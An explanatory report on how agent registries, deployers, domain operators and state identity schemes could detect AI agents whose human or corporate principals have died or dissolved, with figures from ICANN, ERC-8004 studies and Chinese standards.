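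Singh proposes that a registry operator publish the keys of many independent users. To enroll, a user signs a random number from the registry to prove they hold the private key without revealing it. The registry then publishes the public key, ideally at a separate address for each user so that one person's misbehavior does not get everyone else blocked. A few mail companies already do something similar, publishing keys for most of the domains that sign their email. Singh has built software that implements the proposal, which is one person's draft and not an adopted standard.

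For orphaned agents, much depends on what the registry checks. Singh suggests that registries could offer different levels of assurance:

- the user holds the key;
- the user holds the key and controls a web domain;
- the user holds the key and the registry has verified the user's legal identity.

Only the last of these reliably links the agent to a person or company. The first shows that two signatures came from the same key, and a domain may lead to a person or only to an old email address.

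In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest a service modeled on Let's Encrypt that would make registration automatic. It could work with software such as AutoGen, letting users request an ID and attach it to their agent without technical work. If the software requested an ID by default during installation, this would address the main cause of low coverage among orphans, because careless people tend to leave default settings alone. With that default, the student would have registered the ticket agent without thinking about it.

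Let's Encrypt can issue certificates automatically because it only checks that an applicant controls a web address. An automatic service for agents could just as easily check that an applicant holds a key, but the resulting record would not name anybody. Requiring an identity document would fix that, but many hobbyists would give up on registering.

The two effects can cancel out, as the earlier illustrative figures show. If automatic registration doubled coverage of orphans from 30% to 60%, but the share of records naming the right principal fell from 80% to 40%, 120 orphans would still surface. The extra records would still let a website block a particular agent, but they would not reveal whether its owner was still there.

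The company that rents out the server may be a better candidate for identifying many self-run agents. It already has a customer account and usually a payment card, and it could sign the agent's traffic without any work by the user. Singh objects that an identity from the hosting platform is lost when the agent moves, and that it makes the platform accountable instead of the person directing the agent. These objections are good ones for an active business, but they matter less for a forgotten agent, which will probably stay where its owner left it and whose host is best placed to switch it off. This approach would not cover agents on home computers.

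Some users will avoid registration however easy it becomes. Chan and colleagues note that a scammer could run an agent privately to avoid passing on an ID. A user can also build an agent from two sessions hosted by a deployer, who may see only the separate sessions. A register would then list the sessions but not the agent that combines them. Other people might give a false name, and agents registered to the sham owners that Hu and Fangting imagine would count toward coverage without revealing who is responsible for them.

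Operators who object to being tracked might refuse an ordinary register but accept anonymous credentials. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an agent registers with an organization called an anchor, which checks that it meets a requirement, such as belonging to a registered corporation. The agent can then prove to a website that some approved anchor has accepted it, without revealing which client it is. But the website could not use the credential to link two visits by the same agent or to block that agent alone. If the student's agent malfunctioned, the website could complain to the anchor, but the anchor could not use the credential to work out which client to investigate.

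The remaining incentive to register is access, because people who want their agents to work will register them if websites refuse unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues warn that without an easy way to register, people who run their own agents could lose access to services or have to use a deployer. That would hurt hobbyists and small businesses, although moving agents to deployers would make orphaned agents easier to find.

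Hadfield and colleagues would reserve the strictest requirements for consequential actions, such as opening a bank account or synthesizing biological materials. Under such a rule, an agent that only compares ticket prices might never need an ID. The register could then cover a small share of orphaned agents overall but a much larger share of those able to do serious damage, so a single coverage figure would be a poor measure of how well it worked.

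## Would a register show that a principal can no longer be reached?

Suppose the student had registered the ticket agent with a real name and a working email address. If the student died a week later, the record would look exactly the same. News of the death has to come from outside, and it can reach a register in only three ways:

- somebody reports it;
- an attempt to contact the principal fails;
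- somebody matches the record to another official record, such as a death or a company's dissolution.

Any of these methods could have exposed the joinery's purchasing agent. Agent registers are too new for anyone to know how often each method works, but the organizations that manage domain names have faced the same problem for years and have published figures on it.

### Waiting for reports

The .us domain is for people and organizations with a connection to the United States, and anyone can use a web form to report that a holder's details are wrong. Registry Services, which runs the domain, received 157 reports in 2025, according to its *usTLD WHOIS Accuracy Annual Report 2025* (2026). It judged 90 of the records inaccurate and 20 accurate, and it rejected 29 reports because the senders never confirmed them.

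In the same year, the company picked 23,955 names at random and checked whether their holders were eligible. The holders of 1,136 names did not complete the check. The company deleted those names and another 34,672 with the same details.

Some of those holders were probably alive but ineligible, so the deletions are not a count of missing people. Still, the deletions suggest that a register's operator will find far more bad records by checking for them than by waiting for the public to complain.

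Reports would probably work even less well for orphaned agents, because the person reporting has to know both that the principal has gone and that the agent exists. The student's family would not know about the agent, and the operators of the websites it visits would not know that the student had died. An employer can know both if it keeps a staff directory that lists agents.

### Testing whether contact details work

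An operator can also write to principals, on a schedule or when something looks wrong. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, ran six rounds of such tests between 2015 and 2018. For the last round, described in the *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Phase 2 Cycle 6 Report* (2018), testers took 12,000 records from a larger sample drawn in January 2018. The sample represented about 185 million names in domains such as .com and .org.

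Each record listed a holder, an administrator and a technical contact. The testers checked whether each contact's details had the right format, and then whether the email bounced, the phone connected and the post office could deliver to the address. A record passed only if the details of all three contacts passed.

| Contact details | Correct format | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.7% | 92.3% |
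| Telephone number | 92.1% | 59.9% |
| Postal address | 88.3% | 98.9% |
| All of these | 82.2% | 55.5% |

Format checks are easy to run, but they miss almost every dead email address, because an abandoned address still has a valid format. They also reject usable details, such as a postal address that lacks a postcode but that the mail carrier can still find.

Only 2% of records had neither a working email address nor a working phone number, but an email that doesn't bounce has only reached a mailbox. A dead person's mailbox can go on accepting messages for years, so the share of holders who would have read an email and replied must have been lower than 92%, perhaps much lower. ICANN planned a further phase to check holders' identities but never ran it. An earlier ICANN study used stricter tests, including searches of postal records and phone listings. It found only 23% of 1,419 records completely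 accurate, according to ITPro's *ICANN: Most web domain registrations are faulty*.

A failed test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the problem may go away within months. ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Project Information* (2023) reports that, in the round that used data from January 2017, ICANN took four or five months to begin following up on failed records. It opened 4,681 cases with registrars, the companies that sell domain names, and closed 2,669 of them before sending any notice. In about half of those, the details had changed since the test, and in another 18% the domain was no longer registered.

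The other 2,012 cases led to at least one notice. Registrars suspended the domain in 69.5% of them, the details were updated in 16.3%, and the registrar confirmed that the original details were correct in 5.9%. Registrars can suspend a domain if its holder doesn't respond in time, so many holders of the suspended domains were probably out of reach or no longer interested. ICANN's categories do not distinguish a dead holder from one who gave a false address.

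The operator of an agent register could try again a few months after failing to reach a principal. As with expired credentials, a longer silence is stronger evidence that the principal can no longer be reached, but any orphaned agents keep running in the meantime.

ICANN's tests also show how a change in privacy law can affect the evidence. The share of records with working phone numbers fell from 74% in the first round to 60% in the last. ICANN thought that some holders or registrars might have removed or altered phone numbers because the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, was about to take effect. If so, part of the fall was a response to the law and not a sign that holders had become harder to find. ICANN paused the tests after the law took effect and had not resumed them by 2023. A register of agents would also contain personal details, so its operator could face the same restrictions.

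### Matching records to deaths and dissolutions

The design in *Law at the Speed of AI* would allow a register of agents to be linked to a register of companies. The operator of the agent register could then learn that a company has been dissolved without waiting for a reply. A match with a dissolved company, like an entry in a personnel record, is much stronger evidence that a principal can no longer be reached than an unanswered email is.

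The method works best for companies, which have unique numbers and a public record of their dissolution. Individuals are harder to match. Many people share a name, so the register would also need a date of birth or an identity number. A principal who lives abroad may not appear in the lists the operator can search. If the register has only a pseudonym or an email address, the operator has nothing to match.

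Matching will also miss owners who have lost their keys or an old email account, since those losses leave no official record.

One match can expose many agents. In the .us audit, each name that failed the check led the company to about 30 others with the same details. Similarly, if a dissolved company had 500 agents, one match would flag all of them. But a mistaken match would flag all 500 agents of a company that was still operating, so somebody should confirm the match before anyone switches the agents off.

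### The owner field in an open agent register

The largest agent register with published measurements is on public blockchains and uses *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard for registering agents so that strangers can find them and judge whether to trust them. The standard took effect on the main Ethereum network in January 2026, and other blockchains have adopted it.

Each entry is a token, a transferable digital certificate held in a wallet, and its owner field contains that wallet's address. Whoever controls the wallet can sell the entry, edit it or let someone else manage it. The entry can also link to a file with the agent's name, a description, a picture and the places where others can contact it. The standard does not require the name of a person or company.

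A sale updates this owner field automatically, so in one sense it can never be out of date. But it contains nothing that can be checked against a list of deaths or dissolved companies. When an owner dies, the wallet still holds the token, so the field doesn't change and is still technically correct.

The wallet may not belong to the agent's principal. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) traced the wallets that received the most entries on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base). Some belonged to platforms that register agents in bulk. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries and passed on 6,909. Another platform, UniAgent, kept 1,243 entries in a shared contract, so a search for the owner of one of those entries would lead to the platform's software.

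Judging by the register, most entries also appear to lack a working agent. Xiong and colleagues examined all 173,473 registrations on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain. Only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service, or about 7% overall. These figures count services that owners declared, some of which may have been offline.

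The earliest entries contained even less information. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000, which people registered within eight hours on January 29. About ten weeks later, 2,144 of them had a link, and only 72 of those links led to usable data. Most of the other links opened an ordinary web page or an error message, or did not respond.

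Most of these dead entries probably never had an agent behind them, so it would be wrong to count them all as orphaned agents. Xiong and colleagues found that owners who add a link after registering nearly always do so within a day, so an entry that is still blank after a week is likely to stay blank and get in the way of a search for orphans.

A broken link that once worked could be a useful clue that the owner has gone, because the file disappears when an owner dies and nobody pays for the website. Liu found that two of the 72 usable files had disappeared by the time he archived them. But on BNB Smart Chain, 81% of entries store the file on the blockchain itself, where it remains available whether or not the owner is alive. Those entries therefore lack one of the few signs that an owner has gone.

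Activity is no better as a sign of a living owner, because an orphaned agent that was still trading would count as active. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 entries on 26 blockchains on August 3, 2026. They also sampled 605 wallets linked to agents that offered tools to other agents, and 445 (74%) had made at least one successful transaction since the start of the year. The share ranged from 40% on a blockchain called Celo to 91% on BNB Smart Chain. The sample covers only agents with a published service, so the share among all entries may be much lower.

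Even the size of the register is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues read the blockchain records directly and found 50,985 entries on Base in May. Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public interface and found 40,591 there in August. If counts of all entries differ this much, estimates of how many have lost their owners will be even rougher.

Other people could report a missing owner through ERC-8004's feedback system. Anyone except an agent's own controllers can leave feedback about the agent, and the standard suggests labels for that feedback, including "reachable" and "ownerVerified". A monitoring service could check owners regularly and publish the results under such a label. Agents themselves are already checked in a similar way. In Liu's data, a single address had submitted 645 of the 980 pieces of feedback, nearly all of them about whether agents were live or trustworthy.

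But false feedback costs almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues estimate that creating or ruining an agent's reputation costs a median of about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as apparently coordinated fake identities. A competitor could therefore report living owners as missing, and an orphaned agent's beneficiaries could report a dead owner as verified. Reviewers' reports about owners would help only if readers knew which reviewers to trust.

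### "Unreachable" agents and silent principals

In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common way for agents to report their condition to a server. Their draft, dated October 16, 2026, includes an "unreachable" state, but it applies to the agent rather than its principal.

Under the protocol, each agent regularly sends a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still running. The agent sets the interval, from one second to five minutes. If the server receives no heartbeat for two and a half intervals, it marks the agent unreachable. An agent with a 10-second interval would be marked unreachable after 25 seconds without a heartbeat.

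An orphaned agent would pass this test because it is still running. The protocol has no corresponding state for an owner or operator. When an agent registers, it gives its name, version, abilities and heartbeat interval, but not the person it works for. The draft defines an operator as the human, or the software acting for a human, responsible for running a group of agents, but it includes no check that the operator can still be reached.

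The protocol comes closest to showing this with a set of states for tasks that are waiting for someone, such as "awaiting-approval" and "input-required". If the joinery's agent needed an owner's permission for an unusually large order, the server would show the task as awaiting approval, perhaps for months after the dissolution. The protocol can detect agents that have stopped making progress, but it is designed to exclude tasks like this one, because people often take a long time to answer. An agent can set a maximum duration for a task, after which the server may mark it "timed-out", but this is optional.

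An approval request that has gone unanswered for three months is still good evidence that something is wrong. A deployer that used the protocol could search for such requests across all its customers in seconds. The search would not find agents that never need approval, and it would not help if the principal ran the server and nobody is left to check it.

Deployers could also apply the heartbeat to principals. If a principal normally logged in at least once a month, the same multiplier would flag them after about 75 days of silence. The protocol allows custom states, so a deployer could add one for silent principals without waiting for a new version.

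Under one of its rules, any message from the agent itself counts as a heartbeat, but messages that others send about it do not. If deployers applied this rule to principals, logging in or changing a payment card would count, but an automatic payment would not. Active customers would rarely have to answer a check-in email, and the joinery's prepaid subscription would not have made its owners look present.

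### Agents that multiply or disappear

The experience with domain names does not fully apply to agent registers. A domain name is a single entry that lapses if nobody renews it, which is why some of ICANN's cases closed without any action. ERC-8004 entries have no expiry date, so the dead ones accumulate.

Agents can also be copied, but if the copies are registered to the same principal, one contact attempt can cover all of them. The 10,000 agents in Liu's data belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest holders had just over half. An operator with a working contact for each wallet could have checked all the agents with 394 messages. The number of messages needed therefore depends mainly on the number of principals, which will probably grow much more slowly than the number of agents.

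Some agents will exist for only a few seconds, while ICANN's follow-up took months. Nobody needs to check the principal of an agent that has already stopped, but if the register keeps the agent's record, the operator may write to the principal anyway. Someone who used an agent for one afternoon months earlier has little reason to reply, and their silence would add to the false alarms. Heartbeats can help by showing which agents are still running, so that the operator writes only to their principals.

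### How many alarms would be false

Even a fairly good contact test produces mostly false alarms if orphaned agents are rare. In an invented example, a register lists 100,000 running agents, each with a different principal, and 1% of the agents are orphaned. The operator emails every principal and asks for a reply.

Among the 1,000 orphaned agents, 90% of the emails get no answer. The other 10% get one, perhaps from a relative or an automatic reply. Among the 99,000 agents with living principals, 10% of the emails go unanswered because the principal is busy, has changed address or thinks the message is spam. That second 10% is probably too low, since about 8% of the records in ICANN's 2018 test had at least one email address that failed, and the test didn't require anyone to reply.

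The operator then compares all the records with lists of deaths and dissolved companies. The comparison correctly matches 60% of the orphans and wrongly matches 0.5% of the others.

| Agents | Orphaned | Not orphaned | Share orphaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All registered agents | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| No reply | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| Official match | 600 | 495 | 55% |
| No reply and an official match | 540 | about 50 | 92% |

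An operator who relied on email alone would list 10,800 agents, and only 8% of the entries would be correct. Using both tests would cut the list to about 590 agents and raise the share of correct entries to 92%. Most of the improvement comes from the official match, which is correct more than half the time on its own.

The general formula for a single test is

share of flagged agents that are orphaned = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

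where p is the share of all agents that are orphaned, s is the share of orphans that the test flags, and f is the share of other agents that it flags by mistake. The result depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured. If only 0.1% of agents were orphaned, fewer than 1% of the unanswered emails would concern orphans, and the combined list would be right only about half the time. If 5% were orphaned, the combined list would be right about 98% of the time.

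The calculation for both tests also assumes that their results are independent within each group. For living principals, this means that those who ignore the email are no more likely than others to be wrongly matched to a death or dissolution. In practice they may well be more likely. A careless owner might both ignore emails and forget to file the company's annual paperwork, so that the authorities dissolve the company while the owner is still trading. A typing error in the record could also affect both tests, by sending the email to the wrong person and matching the wrong company.

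If 40% of the 495 wrongly matched principals also failed to reply, instead of 10%, the combined list would include 198 agents with living principals, and about 73% of its entries would be correct.

For orphans, independence means that a principal is equally likely to leave an email unanswered whether or not they appear in an official list. This may not hold, because a dissolved company's mailbox may close with the company, while an individual's account may keep sending automatic replies. In that case, more than 540 orphans would fail both tests.

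The combined list still misses 460 of the 1,000 orphans. For 360 of these, nobody replied and no official record matched, perhaps because the principal had lost the keys or registered under a pseudonym. These 360 are mixed in with about 9,850 living principals who also did not reply. Another email to the same address would do little to separate them, because an address that bounced once will probably bounce again. Phone calls might do more. If they reached 80% of the living principals and nobody answered for the orphans, the orphans' share of the remaining list would rise from under 4% to about 15%.

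## Who would hold the records, who could search them and who would act

Calling ten thousand silent principals takes money and a complete list of them. The timber merchant with an unpaid invoice already has the identifier of the joinery's agent and needs only the record linked to it.

Most identifier designs serve merchants. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) describes one of the more detailed designs, as part of a proposed protocol for dealings between agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft that the IETF has not adopted, and the June 2026 version was due to expire on December 3.

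Every agent in this scheme starts with a signed document. A 256-bit code computed from the document becomes the agent's Agent-ID. The document also contains an Owner-ID, which leads to the legal identity of the person or organization accountable for the agent. The agent sends both IDs with every request, and servers must refuse a request that lacks an Owner-ID. The organization that issued the document keeps the owner's record. Hood calls this organization a governance platform.

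A year after the dissolution, the joinery's agent would still meet these requirements, because its Owner-ID would still lead to a record of the company. Other systems may store both IDs indefinitely and refresh them when notified of a revocation. Without a revocation, nothing would prompt them to check again.

Hood also specifies how an investigator can ask an agent's server for a particular log entry, the agent's latest entry, or recent changes in its status. Each request requires an identifier. The draft has no request that lists every agent whose owner no longer exists, and nobody could compile that list by guessing Agent-IDs, since there are about 10^77 possible ones.

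A search gives its user much more power than a lookup by identifier. The searcher supplies a condition, such as "the agent is running and its principal is a dissolved company", and gets every record that meets it.

### Six possible holders

| Holder | What it stores | What it can learn about a lost principal | Who can query it | Can it suspend the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Customer account, payments, logins, the agent's logs | Long silence, failed payments, bounced emails | Its own staff; outsiders through legal process | Yes, and it can shut the agent down |
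| Employer | Agents and their sponsors | Staff departures, but not its own collapse | Its administrators | Yes, by disabling the agent's identity |
| Third-party register with escrow | The agent's profile and the link to its principal | Little, unless it contacts principals or checks official lists | Counterparties for the profile; the principal's name only after harm and due process | It could at most withdraw the identifier |
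| State | Identity codes, and possibly verified identities | Deaths and dissolutions, if it links its own registers | Officials, and others as the law allows | It can suspend a registration or order a host to act |
| Domain-name operator | The domain holder's contact details | Missed renewals, bounced emails, failed checks | Anyone for a single name; few people for the whole list | It can suspend the domain but not the program |
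| Public blockchain | A wallet address and an optional file | Almost nothing | Anyone, for every entry | No, because it has no central operator |

Finding orphaned agents requires a list of agents and evidence that some of their principals are gone. Few record holders have both. A public blockchain has only the list, and an escrow service may not disclose the names it holds until an agent has caused harm. An employer has both, but only for its own agents and only while it still exists.

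Deployers have more evidence than most proposals use, but each deployer sees only its own customers. If someone dies leaving agents with five companies, the family has to find and inform all five, and a company that hears of the death has no standard way to tell the others.

A shared register could fix this, because one report of a death would cover every agent the person had. This is probably the best argument for such a register as a way to deal with orphaned agents. But some designs would divide the records again. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), another individual draft, proposes a federated system, in which a search would presumably have to go to each member.

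### China's identity codes

China's government appears to be further along than any other. On June 26, 2026, it released GB/Z 185-2026, seven guidance documents on how agents from different companies should find, recognize and work with one another. One aim is a single identity framework for all AI agents, as Cao reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026).

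Part 2 of the series covers identity codes, and Part 3 covers registration, accounts, credentials and authentication. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) outlines the process:

1. An identity registration service provider verifies the agent.
2. The provider opens an account, assigns a code that belongs to that agent alone, and issues credentials.
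3. Before two agents deal with each other, each authenticates the other.
4. The registration can change later, through an update, suspension, reactivation or revocation.

The ministry describes the codes as traceable but does not explain whether a record has to name a responsible person or company, or why a code would be revoked. A provider that verifies an agent presumably finds out who submitted it, but only at the start, when the joinery would have passed the check too. To catch orphaned agents, the scheme would need a rule that suspends a company's codes when the company dissolves, and the ministry mentions no such rule.

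Still, a scheme that can suspend and reactivate codes already has most of the mechanisms it would need. Reactivation matters because some suspensions will be mistakes.

Agents in key industries had received more than 2,000 codes by late July, according to the state broadcaster's report *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (蔡, 2026). The pilots may not provide much evidence about lost principals, because the first pilot users include Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, none of which is likely to disappear (马, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*).

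The guidance is voluntary for now. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that the national standards body plans to make the identity code standards mandatory once pilot organizations have tested them. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a code. Mandatory codes would cover many agents that a voluntary register misses, though people who run their own agents could still ignore the rule.

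A search might also have to cover more than one register. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has opened its agent identity network to outside users, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

In November 2026, eleven Chinese agencies issued rules on distributed digital identity, a form of online identity that users control and can take from one platform to another (京报网, the Beijing Daily's website, *分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定*, 2026). The rules barely apply to agents, since Article 34 only encourages the use of these identities for agent identifiers and registration is voluntary.

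Yet the rules show how a state could identify lost principals more reliably than a private register can. The police verify the identities of Chinese individuals, and the authority in charge of company codes verifies companies. The police also run the household registers that record deaths. If an agent's code were linked to one of these identities, officials could match it to official records by number instead of by name. The articles on registration and use do not require anyone to do so.

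### An American request for agent identities

The United States is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said the government had no unified way to establish an AI agent's identity across its agencies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the IDs he wants to digital birth certificates. Cossa's office planned to start testing identity tools in the fall.

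Cossa was talking about access to data, which a shared identity system would help control. The system could also help find agents left behind when an agency closes an office or a program ends, because one team could search across agencies. But a birth certificate records only who was responsible at the beginning, so the government would also have to record each change of responsibility, much as an employer does when a sponsor leaves.

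### Domain names for agents

DNSid, another proposal, uses the Domain Name System, which directs internet users to websites and mail servers. It came from Innovation Labs, then a division of the domain registry company Identity Digital. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined as an adviser in July, according to *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026). The division became a separate company, Known, in September.

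CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* describes DNSid, which gives each agent its own name under a domain that the accountable person or company controls. Public records under that name point to the agent's cryptographic keys, history and current status. The design is meant to preserve accountability even after the agent retires or its keys change. Like AGTP, DNSid is an individual draft and not an IETF standard.

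The joinery's agent would have a name ending in the company's own domain name. If nobody paid to renew the domain, the agent's name would stop working and the merchant's next check would fail, without the domain operator having to know that the owners had gone.

An orphaned agent's domain may stay registered because its owners paid years in advance or a stored card keeps renewing it. If the domain lapses, anyone can register it. The new holder could publish records under the agent's old name and appear to be responsible for it, or take control of how others see it. Counterparties might detect the change if they had kept copies of the old keys and history and compared them.

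Searching is also awkward because a domain operator has a list of the domains it manages but normally not of the names beneath them, which are kept on the holder's own servers or by a company the holder pays. The operator can write to domain holders, but it might discover that the joinery was gone without learning that it had an agent. Suspending the domain would also disable the joinery's email, which may be the only contact address others have.

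### Who would have a reason to search

Most of the people with the clearest reasons to look for orphaned agents cannot access the records. The joinery's creditors might want the agent's prepaid balance. An insurer would want to know about an unmanaged risk, and the merchant would want to know that the agent is orphaned before sending more timber.

A deployer can search its own records, but its incentive to do so depends on how the customer pays. An orphaned agent on a monthly subscription brings in money and no complaints for as long as the card works. The joinery paid for three years in advance, so its deployer would save computing costs by stopping the agent, unless it had to refund the balance. In both cases, the deployer risks angering a customer if it stops an agent that isn't orphaned.

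A government can give itself permission to search the records, and it already has lists of deaths and company dissolutions. But the office that records dissolutions is not responsible for software, and an AI regulator is likely to spend its time on agents that have harmed someone. Neither office is likely to be blamed for missing an orphaned agent that buys market reports.

The duty to search will therefore probably have to be explicit. Otherwise searches may lapse, as ICANN's tests of domain holders' contact details did.

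A law could require whoever issues an agent's credential to compare its records with the public list of dissolved companies once a month. The issuer already has the records and can suspend the credential, so no outsider would have to see them. The checks would not take long either. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 agents, official lists flagged 1,095. A clerk who spent ten minutes on each would need about 180 hours, and later rounds would be shorter because they would cover only new deaths and dissolutions.

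Liability could also give deployers a good reason to read the list, if they had to pay for damage an agent did more than, say, 60 days after its principal's dissolution became public.

A register could also let an executor or liquidator ask for every agent listed under the name of the dead person or the company. Executors and liquidators already have to gather that principal's property, and they would see only the affairs that the law has put them in charge of. Hood describes records indexed by owner as well as by agent, so a governance platform could probably do this, although the draft does not define this kind of request.

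This would have been an easy way to find the joinery's agent if a liquidator had handled the dissolution. It would work for the student's ticket agent only if the family thought to ask. A question about AI agents on the standard probate forms might prompt them and would cost almost nothing.

### Tracking, leaks and surveillance

Any register that can reveal missing principals also contains records about living ones, who are probably the large majority. Flanagan (2026) raises this privacy problem in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* while describing the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. One session dealt with tracing how agents delegate tasks and interact. In another, two working groups discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it.

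An identifier shared by every copy of a program cannot show that one copy has lost its principal and become orphaned. But an identifier that picks out one person's agent more precisely can also reveal more about that person.

In Flanagan's example, ordinary web tracking might show that a traveler looked at several airlines, while an agent's requests might reveal the traveler's medical condition, spending limit and plan to attend a job interview without their employer finding out. Services that could link an agent's activities could piece together a detailed account of its user's life. Flanagan also points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

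Jonathan Zittrain proposed license plates for agents in 2024. The Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026) describes a workshop he helped organize in March, where one question was how anonymous such plates should be.

Counterparties do not need to know who an agent's principal is. Pairwise pseudonyms can hide the principal's identity from them, and a search for orphaned agents still works as long as one record holder can see the real identity. A merchant, for example, would only have to learn that the agent's registration was no longer valid.

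Pseudonyms can also hinder the holder's search. Hood suggests that owners who want to keep their activities separate could use several Agent-IDs under different Owner-IDs. Someone with 20 agents might have 20 Owner-IDs. If the platform cannot connect them, a report of the person's death will lead it to only one agent, and the other 19 will keep running.

Escrow is a stricter barrier, because a search for harmless orphans would break its rules. The simplest change would be to let the holder compare its records with official lists, such as lists of deaths, and disclose only the matches. If the list of deaths is also confidential, a cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two organizations find the entries they have in common without showing each other the rest.

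This reduces the conflict between privacy and searching, but the conflict remains for people who do not want any organization to know which agents are theirs. They would need an agent whose authority expires unless they renew it, because a search cannot find a principal whom nobody has identified.

Leaks are a harder problem. A list of who uses which agents would interest thieves, employers and spies. A search for orphaned agents needs only each agent's identifier, its principal, a contact address, its host and the date when someone last confirmed the principal. It does not need the agent's instructions or a history of its actions. Hood proposes a complete record of each agent's actions for audits, but that record could be stored separately. Names alone are not enough to match principals to death records, however, so even the limited records needed for a search may include dates of birth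 or identity numbers, which are among the worst details to leak.

Requests to delete personal data can also leave records with no principal. Hood proposes that platforms either blank out the personal details or mark the Owner-ID as revoked and restrict access to the old entries. A platform that did this while the agent was still running could no longer check whether the owner was alive. Before doing so, it could ask the owner to stop the agent or name someone else.

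The most serious objection is that governments might build such a system to clean up abandoned software and later use it for surveillance. A system that can list every agent with a dead principal can also, with a different search condition, list every agent that belongs to a journalist or a member of an opposition party.

China's November rules restrict companies more clearly than they restrict the state. A company that provides identity services may not link a user's identifier to other accounts unless this is necessary and the user agrees, and it may not use verification data for profiling. The authorities that verify identities must also protect personal data, but they must keep complete records of the process for supervision and audit.

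As one safeguard, the government could publish the names of dissolved companies and each holder could check its own records against the list, so that no agency receives a copy of the register. Courts could still order a holder to disclose a particular record. This is a good arrangement where courts are independent, but elsewhere officials can demand the whole register, and no technical design will prevent that.

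Another safeguard is to require registration only from businesses and governments and exempt personal agents. The search would then miss the student's ticket agent and many others like it. That seems acceptable for agents that can do little damage, because the alternative is a government list of everyone's personal agents. The exemption would be harder to defend for a personal agent that trades large sums.

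### What should happen after a match

A match does not prove that an agent is orphaned, so the holder needs something it can do before shutting the agent down.

| Step | Who could take it | Effect on an orphaned agent | Cost if the principal is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Anyone with contact details | None, unless a colleague or heir responds | An unnecessary message |
| Suspension | The credential's issuer or the deployer | It loses its authority or stops working, but its data remain | Lost service until the principal objects |
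| Successor | An heir, liquidator or court, with the register recording the change | Someone can decide whether to keep it | A stranger may gain control |
| Shutdown | The deployer or host | It stops for good | The principal loses the agent and perhaps its data |

Notice should go to everyone named in the agent's record, including the deployer and any successor, because another message to the missing principal will achieve little. Suspending the agent, like letting a credential expire, is then a further test of whether anyone is still responsible for it.

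In the earlier invented example, the operator's final list of about 590 agents included about 50 mistakes. If the operator suspended every agent on the list for a month and nine in ten of the living principals came forward, about five mistakes would remain.

Some agents do work that should not stop even for a day. If an agent adjusts the ventilation in a hospital, someone has to take over its work before anyone suspends it. For most other agents, blocking new purchases and contracts may be enough at first.

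Finding a successor is partly a legal question. An heir or liquidator may already own the agent without knowing it. In English law, property that a company still owns when it dissolves generally passes to the Crown, so the joinery's prepaid balance might belong to the Crown. A deployer that deleted everything on the day of the match could destroy somebody else's property or evidence.

The record of a succession should also show that the successor has accepted the job, which Microsoft's automatic transfers of sponsorship do not ensure. Hood, by contrast, requires a new founding document for each change of owner, which produces a new Agent-ID, so nobody can inherit an agent by accident. But the agent may have to rebuild any permissions and reputation attached to its old ID, and some heirs may decide that taking it over isn't worth the trouble.

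If nobody accepts the agent within a set time, the host should shut it down, so the record has to name the host as well as the principal. The joinery's deployer is the host. It could stop the purchasing agent, cancel any open orders and keep the logs until the deadline for claims had passed.
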